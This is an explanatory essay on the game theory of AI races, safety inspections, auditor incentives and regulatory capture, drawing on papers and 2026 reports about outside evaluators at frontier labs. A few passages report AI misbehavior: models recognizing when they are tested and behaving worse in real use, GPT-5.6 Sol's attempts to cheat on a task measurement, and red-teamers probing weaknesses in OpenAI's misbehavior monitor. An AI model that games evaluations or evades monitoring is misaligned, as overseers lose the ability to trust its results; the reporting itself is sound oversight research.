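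In an example with strong enmity between the states, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When m is low, luck matters a lot and cutting safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it, and a state that sees it is far behind has almost none. When m is high, small leads decide the race, and rivals who discover that they are close drop their precautions.

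Cold War history includes an example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and American planners, who couldn't check, believed they were far behind. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was public, and it pushed the United States, a close rival, to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

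The findings of Emery-Xu and colleagues are compatible with those of Fudenberg and Koh because the two models differ in what the information is about and what its recipient can do with it. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state learns how capable its rival is and then chooses its level of safety once, with no later chance to respond, so the information can only change how hard it competes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm learns how its rival is behaving and can respond by speeding up, which gives the rival a reason to hold back. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect information to have a different effect where agreements are possible, because each state can then make its conduct depend on the other's. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes one such agreement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep to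 it without outside enforcement.

For the grim trigger to work, a firm needs to know whether its rival has kept to the agreed pace. It doesn't need to know the rival's test scores, its methods or the exact size of the gap between them. Developers could therefore arrange for an evaluator to confirm compliance and publish nothing else, which would support the threat of retaliation while giving close rivals less reason to panic.

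Even news about a rival's conduct can do harm if stopping is permanent and the firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay, and each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. If detection is slow enough, two firms can race forever even when each knows the other is rational. When they are unsure whether the other is rational, faster detection also reduces what a firm loses by continuing while it waits for proof that its rival has stopped.

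Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which the hazard is ten times the discount rate and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm waits for the other to show that it is willing to stop, and racing is the only outcome. If the delay is shorter still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow almost immediately. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an understanding to stop, even though a large improvement would secure it. Reversible pauses are less exposed to this problem because a firm that finds it has stopped alone can start again.

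### How much depends on the assumptions

One result from *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if they can observe each other perfectly. Each firm knows that the others will see it stop, and that each stop will lead to another until the last firm also prefers to stop. This requires every firm to be willing to stop and every stop to be visible. If a firm thinks each rival is 90% likely to cooperate, and that their decisions are independent, it can be 90% confident of full cooperation with one rival but only 66% confident with four. Firms may also be more eager to race in a crowded industry, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves little, but in that three-developer model each developer fixes its research share for the whole takeoff, so none can threaten to speed up later.

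In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, all the danger also comes from the leading firm, so a laggard that hurries to catch up does no harm. That is hard to reconcile with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title is its main result. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine the case where the eventual loser's carelessness also adds to the risk. Each side then takes less care because it gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

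*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers would have to estimate it, and they might pace themselves to a limit that is already too high. In the worked case, pacing above the true threshold is worth 0.294 to each firm, less than the 0.345 from racing, because the firms give up growth and remain in danger. If they never learn which side of the threshold they are on, they prefer pacing to racing only when they are at least 48% confident that their pace is safe. Research that locates the threshold more precisely could therefore help an agreement as much as better monitoring. Rivals would also have to believe the same estimate, or one firm would mistake the other's careful progress for a breach.

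In the model, the threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do. In reality, its speed depends on how much they spend on safety. In the calibration used in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety budget. If g responded in the same way, raising it from 0.50 to 0.55, the point beyond which racing from every position stops being an equilibrium in the worked case, would take 44% more safety spending. This is a rough comparison between two quite different models, but it suggests that safety spending could move an industry from one range to another. In Gan's baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research and using more of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capability. Competing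 firms may not do this unprompted, because a higher threshold benefits both of them and each has a reason to leave the spending to the other.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. The paper notes that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the losses to society. The faster profits grow, the more dangerous racing must be before the firms will hold back. If safety advances at half of racing speed, the hazard is constant, and profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, pacing becomes possible once racing carries about a 5% annual chance of disaster. If profits instead double every year, that chance must reach 29%. People who share the danger but not the profits would want the firms to slow down at a much lower level of risk.

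## What makes a developer follow rules that are hard to check?

A government acting for the wider public can demand more caution than developers would choose, but it must then check whether they comply. Inspection games model this problem as a contest between an inspector with limited resources and someone who would gain from breaking a rule. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied how best to use a fixed number of inspections, for example to investigate tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Researchers have since applied inspection games to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution, according to von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

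### Why a bigger fine may not reduce violations

Suppose a rule requires a developer to run costly safety tests before its staff use a new model. A developer that skips the tests gains G = 10 if it isn't caught and loses F = 40 if it is. An inspection costs the regulator c = 2 and always reveals a violation. A violation does 20 worth of harm unless the regulator catches it, so a detection is worth D = 20. The table gives the regulator's payoff first in each pair.

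| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | (−2, 0) | (−2, −40) |
| Regulator doesn't inspect | (0, 0) | (−20, 10) |

The only equilibrium here is for the regulator to choose at random whether to inspect and the developer to choose at random whether to comply, each with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. With any pair of fixed choices, one side has a reason to switch. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, which makes the inspections wasteful, so the regulator stops. Once it stops, the developer breaks the rules, and the regulator has reason to start again.

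If the regulator inspects with probability q, a violation earns the developer 10(1 − q) − 40q on average, while compliance earns 0. These payoffs are equal when q = G/(G + F) = 10/50, or 20%. If the developer violates with probability p, an inspection prevents 20p of harm on average and costs 2. The harm prevented equals the cost when p = c/D = 2/20, or 10%.

If F rises to 90, the inspection rate falls to 10/100, or 10%, half of what it was. The violation rate stays at 10% because it equals c/D, which doesn't depend on F. A higher fine discourages the developer at first, but the regulator then finds fewer violations and inspects less, until violating is as tempting as before. The regulator saves nothing overall. Halving inspections cuts their average cost from 0.4 to 0.2, but the chance of an undetected violation rises from 8% to 9%, which adds 0.2 of harm.

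Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, derived this result for police and speeding drivers and extended it to regulated industries. He argued that economists had treated the chance of an inspection like the chance of rain, as if it didn't depend on what drivers did. He called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. Rewards for good behavior have the same problem as fines, because they also lead the police to inspect less. Tsebelis concluded that reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs. In the example, either halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the value of a detection halves the violation rate to 5%. If an inspection costs more than a detection is worth, the regulator never inspects and the developer always violates.

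The result contradicts the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that the best deterrent to crime combines very high penalties with very little detection. According to Spengler, of the University of York, Tsebelis replied that this works only if the chance of detection doesn't respond to what offenders do. Laboratory studies partly support Tsebelis. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models one AI system that solves problems and another that audits it, reports that in these studies higher punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game using findings mainly from British criminal justice, and also concludes that severity may matter, though less reliably than incentives for obeying the law. Higher fines therefore probably deter some violations, but fewer than they would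 if inspections continued at the old rate.

### Committing to inspect

A regulator does better if it can commit publicly to an inspection rate. Michael Maschler analyzed this case in 1966, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call it leadership by the inspector. If the regulator commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, a violation loses the developer money on average. The developer also knows the rate won't fall if it behaves well, so it always complies. The regulator's expected loss drops from 2 to about 0.4, which is the cost of the inspections. The higher fine now helps too. With F = 90, the regulator needs to inspect only slightly more than 10% of the time, and its loss falls to about 0.2.

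This works only if the regulator prefers compliance to catching offenders. An agency that keeps the fines it collects, or is praised only for imposing penalties, might prefer some violations to continue.

The regulator announces the odds of an inspection but not the dates. Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel" to decide each time whether to inspect, with a probability that outsiders can verify. The hard part is keeping to the announced odds. Tsebelis thought that his result would hold even if the police chose their patrol rate first, because they would want to cut patrols once drivers obeyed the law. A regulator whose inspections keep finding nothing faces the same temptation, and it may also have political reasons for leniency. A legal duty to inspect at a minimum rate, with a protected budget, would make the commitment more believable.

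A fixed number of inspections can deter violations less well than a fixed chance of inspection each month. Suppose G = 10 and F = 40, the regulator has one inspection for two months, and the developer sees when the inspector comes. Under von Stengel's formulas, the regulator inspects in the first month with probability 1/6, and otherwise in the second. If the inspector comes in the first month, the developer can safely violate in the second, so it can expect to gain about 1.7. If the regulator instead decided independently each month whether to inspect, with a probability slightly above 20%, the developer could not expect to gain from violating, and the regulator would make fewer than half as many inspections on average.

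The developer escapes detection in this example because an inspection reveals only what is happening at the time. If inspectors can also read reliable records of earlier conduct, they can catch violations committed while they were away.

### When inspections miss things

An AI inspection may well miss a violation. If it detects an existing violation with probability d, the regulator has to inspect at the rate G/((G + F)d) to deter the developer. If the regulator can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, the violation rate is c/(dD).

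| Chance that an inspection finds a violation | Inspection rate needed, F = 40 | Inspection rate needed, F = 90 | Violation rate without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 15% | no rate is enough | 67% | 100% at F = 40, 67% at F = 90 |

In the last row, the size of the fine matters even without commitment. With F = 40, the developer gains by violating even if the regulator inspects every time, but the regulator can deter violations with F = 90. A large fine can therefore make up for weak inspections, provided the regulator carries them out.

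### When a developer can refuse to join

A developer can refuse to join a voluntary scheme, and a country can stay out of an international one. A forum post from August 2026 explains how this limits the fine. Its author has no formal training in game theory and its numbers are only illustrative, but the argument is easy to check.

In the post's example, membership is worth 0.48 to a developer, and following the rules costs 0.20. A member that cheats avoids this cost and gains a further 0.35, but spends 0.10 on hiding the violation. The scheme punishes a cheat with probability 0.50 and an honest member, by mistake, with probability 0.06. Staying out is worth 0. For a fine F, the payoffs are:

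- honest member: 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.06F
- cheating member: 0.48 + 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.50F

A developer does better by being honest than by cheating if the fine, F, is above 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02. It does better by joining honestly than by staying out if F is below 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67. A fine below the first threshold encourages cheating, and one above the second drives away honest developers who fear being penalized wrongly.

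Better detection lowers the minimum fine without changing the maximum. Fewer false sanctions lower the minimum and raise the maximum. If the scheme wrongly punishes about 19% of honest members instead of 6%, or catches only about 16% of cheats instead of 50%, no fine can meet both limits.

The post assumes that the value of membership rises in proportion to the share of frontier AI capacity that the scheme covers and can credibly verify. At a fine of 1.46, honest membership is worthwhile only if that share exceeds 36%. The earliest members would therefore need some other reason to join, such as access to a large market.

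Tsebelis's objection applies to this model too, because the model treats the chance of detection as fixed, which would require inspectors to keep inspecting after cheating became rare. The upper limit on the fine matters less under a compulsory national law, since a developer can avoid the law only by leaving the market or moving its work abroad.

### What outsiders can see inside an AI company

Many safety rules concern work that never appears in a released product, such as how a company trains its models and what its staff let them do. Outside testers have traditionally seen little of this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the model, the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before answering) and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

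Frontier AI developers gave outside evaluators more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The table compares three of these arrangements, using Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

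| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow scope | OpenAI selects the material |
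| Publication | No company veto on findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Apollo can report what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Thezvi welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

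Embedded evaluators can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. METR's *Updates* describe how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for spotting misbehaving AI and found several new weaknesses. In the inspection game, such access makes each inspection more likely to succeed, and a permanent presence also makes it easier to inspect again. A four-month visit helps less with repeat inspections because the company knows when it will end.

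Embedded evaluators still depend on the company for much of their evidence. Anthropic supplied the internal documents, written answers and interviews that METR used for its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. METR has acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. Evaluators with their own access to internal systems are harder to mislead, but they could still miss work that a company kept off those systems.

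Models can make inspection harder by recognizing when they are being tested. In its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, METR (2026) saw a risk that this ability had made the test results less reliable. A developer could hide nothing and still pass such an inspection with a model that behaves worse in real use.

### When it is unclear whether anyone broke the rule

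Evaluators can have all the evidence and still disagree about what it means. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. If a law had required extra precautions above some level of ability, OpenAI and its regulator could have used the same data to support opposite conclusions.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a weak sample and poor framing. But a weak argument that a risk is low doesn't show that the risk is high. A regulator would have to decide whether the law required Anthropic to be safe or to prove that it was safe. A requirement to prove safety is much easier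 to enforce, because the regulator can find the proof inadequate without having to show that there is a danger.

Developers can also challenge the tests. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute criticized many tests of deceptive behavior for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A company facing a large fine would have good reason to raise such criticisms.

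Some violations are a matter of degree, with no simple line between an honest company and a cheat. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models rules that require a company to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to do this, the auditor chooses how intensively to check, and the chance of detection depends on both choices.

Ambiguous rules make regulators more likely to miss cheats and to punish honest developers. In the forum post's example, suppose ambiguity lowers the chance of sanctioning a cheat from 50% to 30% and raises the chance of sanctioning an honest developer from 6% to 15%. No fine would then work, because it would have to be above 3 to deter cheating and below 1.87 to keep honest members. Regulators can reduce ambiguity by writing rules about what an auditor can verify, such as whether the developer ran a given test or kept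 a complete log. But a developer can obey such rules and still release a dangerous model, so the rules work best when the test or log is closely connected to the danger.

### When the fine can't be large enough

A fine can't take more than a company has. Suppose a developer has assets worth 100 and loses all of them if the regulator catches a violation in time to matter. To deter a violation worth 10, the chance of being caught in time has to exceed 10/110, or about 9%. To deter one worth 200, it has to exceed 200/300, or about 67%. A violation that might win the race to a much more powerful AI could be worth more than everything the developer owns today, so the regulator would need near-certain detection when the stakes were highest. Lawmakers usually cap fines too, and the cap may be far below the company's assets.

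These figures assume that the developer loses its gain when it is caught. If it keeps the gain, such as the knowledge from a forbidden training run, a violation worth 200 leaves it 100 better off even after it pays everything it has. Tsebelis similarly concludes that the target of economic sanctions always violates if the penalty is smaller than the benefit. A regulator can do better by taking away the gain, for example by forbidding the developer to use or sell the model.

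The harm to the public can also be far greater than the company's assets. The company could not pay a fine that matched that harm, and the worst disasters might leave no one able to enforce it. Regulators therefore have to penalize dangerous conduct before it causes harm, which again requires inspectors who can recognize such conduct.

Embedded evaluators can publish a critical report, but they don't impose fines. The report may drive away customers or bring in a regulator. If it does neither, the evaluators have made the developer more likely to be caught breaking a rule but have given it little reason to fear being caught.

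### Who pays and chooses the auditor

The violation rate also depends on the auditor's own payoffs. Suppose an auditor gains 20 in reputation from detecting a violation but loses 15 in future work from the company it exposed, for a net gain of 5. With inspections still costing 2, the violation rate in the example rises from 10% to 40%. If the auditor expects to lose more than 18 in future work, it has no reason to look for violations.

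Paying auditors for each violation they find isn't an easy solution. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites research showing that rewards for inspectors can change violation rates in unexpected directions. Such payments would also encourage auditors to make false accusations, which drive honest developers out of voluntary schemes.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

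According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free usage and access to models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes its findings could choose another evaluator next time.

Control over publication is another source of pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but to judge a risk, evaluators may need information that companies regard as trade secrets. One proposal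 was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less.

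*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards that other industries already use, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to an audited company, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. It also notes that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they might audit, so strict rules could leave few qualified people eligible to do the work. These safeguards would still let a developer choose its auditor. A regulator could remove that choice by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers. The auditors would also need a legal right of entry, because otherwise a developer could refuse to let them in.

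## Why would a regulator enforce the rules?

In the inspection game, the regulator has a reason to inspect because it bears the harm from every violation it misses. A real agency, however, may receive the same budget whether or not it catches anyone, while inspections use up its staff time, money and political goodwill. Whether it enforces the rules then depends on what it gains and loses by doing so.

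Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, study this problem with evolutionary game theory. This approach assumes a population of players in each role who copy whoever is doing better, whereas ordinary game theory usually assumes that players work out their best choice in advance. The share of developers who are safe, y, changes at the rate y(1 − y) multiplied by the difference between the payoffs of safe and unsafe developers. Change is slow when nearly everyone behaves alike, because there are few others to copy. An outcome is stable if the few who try something else do worse, so nobody copies them.

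### When enforcement earns nothing

In the model, users choose whether to adopt AI, developers either build safe AI or save money by building unsafe AI, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. The table shows the payoffs to the user, developer and regulator, in that order, when the user adopts AI. Most of the numbers come from the paper's simulations. With these payoffs, users are slightly worse off with unsafe AI than with no AI.

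| | Regulator enforces | Regulator doesn't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | (4, 3.5, 3.5) | (4, 3.5, 4) |
| Unsafe developer | (−0.4, 2.5, 3) | (−0.4, 4, 4) |

The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever someone uses the AI. Enforcement costs it 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5, so it always does better by not enforcing. Once regulators stop enforcing, developers save 0.5 by skipping safety. Users would then lose 0.4 by adopting AI, so they stop using it and everyone ends up with nothing. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, people keep using it and it stays unsafe. A larger fine changes neither outcome because regulators don't impose it.

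### Rewards and watchful users

If the government pays a regulator 2 for each unsafe developer it catches, the regulator gains 1 by enforcing against an unsafe developer and loses 0.5 by enforcing against a safe one. Enforcement is then worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. If everyone uses AI, safety is worthwhile for developers only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Each side therefore keeps reacting to the other, as in the inspection game, with enforcement falling once unsafe developers become scarce and recovering once they are common.

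In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely from some starting points, while users keep trusting AI. From others, users never start trusting it, regulators have no funding to win, and the simulation settles into a state with no adoption, no safety and no enforcement. In the model's equations, an average of two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce the rules over a full cycle. Doubling the fine would halve the average share of regulators who enforce but leave the average share of developers who comply unchanged, as in Tsebelis's argument about police and drivers.

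The paper also describes safe developers and idle regulators as a stable combination, but under its equations it is unstable, because a developer that nobody inspects increases its payoff by 0.5 by becoming unsafe. The combination can still last a long time if nearly all developers are safe, because there are few unsafe ones to imitate.

The cycle arises because regulators earn the reward only by finding violations. Users can supply a reward that doesn't depend on violations if they can see each regulator's record and adopt AI only when its regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding of 4 even if every developer is safe, so spending 0.5 on enforcement is worthwhile. The model can then reach a stable outcome with trusting users, safe developers and active regulators. This outcome is no longer stable if enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding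 it protects. In the simulations at that cost, users avoid AI that would harm them if unsafe. With less risky AI, cycles occur if the reward for catching offenders is high enough.

Users can discipline regulators only if they know which ones do their job. Alalawi and colleagues suggest registering models, so users can match each one to its evaluations, and having regulators publish their test plans in advance. Even then, users can discipline regulators only over harms they notice and suffer themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to write software has little reason to stop using it because it might help a stranger build a weapon.

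*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats regulation as fixed and looks more closely at users, who deal with a developer repeatedly and incur a cost each time they check its behavior. After the first round, an unsafe developer loses users who always check but keeps those who never do. Safe, widely used AI emerges if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. Developers can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them completely.

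### How to pay an auditor

Governments can also delegate the checking to private auditors. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must use an auditor and the government pays the auditors. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, but its higher costs make its payoff 1 lower than that of a careless auditor, which catches nobody. Companies can see how careful their auditor is before they decide how to behave, but the government can't, so it has to base its payments on what it learns later.

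It could pay every auditor a flat 1.2, pay a bounty of 1.2 only for catching an unsafe company, or pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the third option a vigilant incentive. The table gives the careful auditor's payoff first and the careless auditor's second.

| What companies do | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
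|---|---|---|---|
| Behave safely only if the auditor is careful | (0.2, 1.2) | (−1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Always behave safely | (0.2, 1.2) | (−1, 0) | (0.2, 1.2) |
| Never behave safely | (0.2, 1.2) | (−0.28, 0) | (−0.57, 0) |

With a flat payment, a careless auditor always earns 1 more than a careful one. A bounty for catching violators fails where careful auditing would do the most good, because companies comply when the auditor is careful, so there is nobody to catch. A larger bounty would attract careful auditors only until companies adapted. The vigilant incentive pays auditors for deterring violations, which makes careful auditing worthwhile if companies respond to it.

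The remedy may not last. If companies come to behave safely whoever audits them, a careless auditor again earns more than a careful one. Auditors may then relax and unsafe conduct can return, so the simulations still contain some careless auditors. The frontier also has fewer than ten leading developers, and the effect is weaker with about ten AI companies than with fifty, according to the published version, *Both eyes open* (2024).

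The comparison explains much of the behaviour in Alalawi and colleagues' model. The model's reward for catching offenders is a bounty, so regulators lose the incentive to enforce the rules when developers follow them. Watchful users act more like a vigilant incentive, because they keep supporting a good regulator even when there are no offenders to catch.

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government agency that does the auditing itself. If the agency detects violations as well as the private auditors do, it deters all unsafe conduct where society wants caution and companies don't, but it also slows companies down where society would rather accept the risk. Bova and colleagues assume here that the agency is always diligent, which Alalawi and colleagues question.

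### When language models play the game

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave language models Alalawi and colleagues' payoffs and told them to act as the user, the developer and the regulator. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large played them in others. Each game lasted either one round or ten.

In one-round games where users could not see the regulator's reputation, regulators played by GPT-4o enforced the rules more often than the theory predicts, but users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt AI. Showing users the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant, even when enforcement was expensive, but it pushed the Mistral Large players towards no adoption, unsafe AI and no enforcement. Over ten rounds, cooperation by GPT-4o's developers and regulators started high and declined,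 while cooperation by Mistral Large's fell at first and then recovered.

The two models had the same payoffs but reacted to the same reform in opposite ways, so their choices are poor evidence of what a real agency would do. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combine the payoffs with attitudes to regulation from their training data. Simulations like these can show which predictions depend on how the players reason. They are also direct evidence of how language models behave, which would matter if agencies used such models to help with regulation. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones may play differently.

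### Capture

A regulator can also bend the rules or their enforcement to favor the firms it regulates, which is called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and that it mainly serves them. A few firms that each stand to gain a great deal will organize and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little won't.

In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled regulatory capture as a problem of hidden information. An agency learns things about a firm that the legislature can't see, and the firm may offer officials favors, such as future jobs, for keeping quiet. The legislature can reward the agency for reporting, make favors harder to deliver, or reduce what the firm gains from silence. Suppose that silence about a failed safety test is worth 100 to a developer, and that half of whatever it spends on favors is wasted.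 It can then offer officials favors worth up to 50 to them, so their reward for reporting has to be at least 50. If the AI model earns billions, no government will pay its officials on that scale, so the legislature has to rely mainly on restricting favors.

Capture can happen without favors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes quickly, firms know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. The policymakers may then adopt the companies' view of the risks, even if no one acts dishonestly.

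For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, most often as a channel of industry influence. Advocacy came next, followed by influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others.

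Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies. These groups could press the regulator to restrict AI for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Choosing between countries

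Companies can also look for a more accommodating government. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, on the website ProMarket, describe regulation within one country as a sequence of moves. The government makes a rule, the company obeys or evades it, the government tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and the company may then leave the market.

Suppose a country gains 10 from a company's services, the company's evasion of a rule does 6 worth of harm, and the company would rather leave than comply. The country gets 4 by tolerating the evasion and 0 by enforcing the rule, so the company can evade it safely. If evasion did 12 worth of harm, the country would be better off enforcing the rule and losing the company. Countries with large markets are in a stronger position because a company has more to lose by leaving them.

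Regulatory arbitrage is the use of differences between countries' rules to escape the strict ones. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the European Union's data protection law. If a company can choose which country's agency supervises it, the weakest agency may in effect decide how strict the law is everywhere. But strict rules can also spread when one large market sets them early and companies find it cheaper to follow them worldwide. Apple adopted the USB-C charging port globally after the EU required it.

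Lancieri and colleagues doubt that EU rules will spread in the same way for AI, since Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe. They expect countries to insist on their own rules in the areas that matter most to them and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They worry most that rules could converge because companies persuade governments everywhere to leave them alone.

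### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Safety rules can be a product of capture if they keep new competitors out. A compliance program that costs 20 takes 2% of revenue at a company earning 1,000 and 40% at one earning 50. An established company might therefore welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule takes a larger share of its challengers' revenue.

Andrew Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. In *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he cited Stigler and called regulation "a potent weapon wielded by incumbent firms". He warned that a hasty response to AI could entrench the largest technology companies. He prefers to punish harm after it is proven, as competition law usually does.

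Ferguson returned to the subject in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and a narrow waiver of competition law so that rivals could discuss safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Ferguson as saying that companies making such requests want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Gomez has his own interest in the matter, since Cohere would have to compete under those rules.

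AI Central, a newsletter, applies the argument to the White House Accord. The companies that signed it already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so turning the accord into law would require little more of them. Smaller developers and those that publish their models openly would have to build all of this from scratch.

The evidence on motives is mixed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* finds that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. In August 2026, Ferguson called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). The leading developers may therefore have no secure position to defend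 yet, but that gives them a reason to want one.

Supporters of regulation reply that a common rule removes a disadvantage of being careful. Bova and colleagues' payoffs illustrate this. Without effective auditing, a careful company with a careless rival spends 1 on safety, loses the race and ends up with −1. If auditors catch the rival 60% of the time and slow it to half the safe speed, the careful company's expected payoff is 39. If both companies are careful, each gets 49. A company that sincerely wants to be careful would therefore ask for binding rules, but so would a company that wanted to exclude competitors, so the request alone is weak evidence of either motive.

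The same law can protect careful companies and shut out new ones. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer developers slows the race, so barriers to entry might reduce the risk of catastrophe. But the remaining companies would be richer and harder to regulate, and their customers would have fewer alternatives. Ferguson prefers that regulators act after harm occurs, which avoids these problems. That approach suits false advertising or a faulty product, but not a disaster that no later penalty could put right.

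### Can a state stop a developer it depends on?

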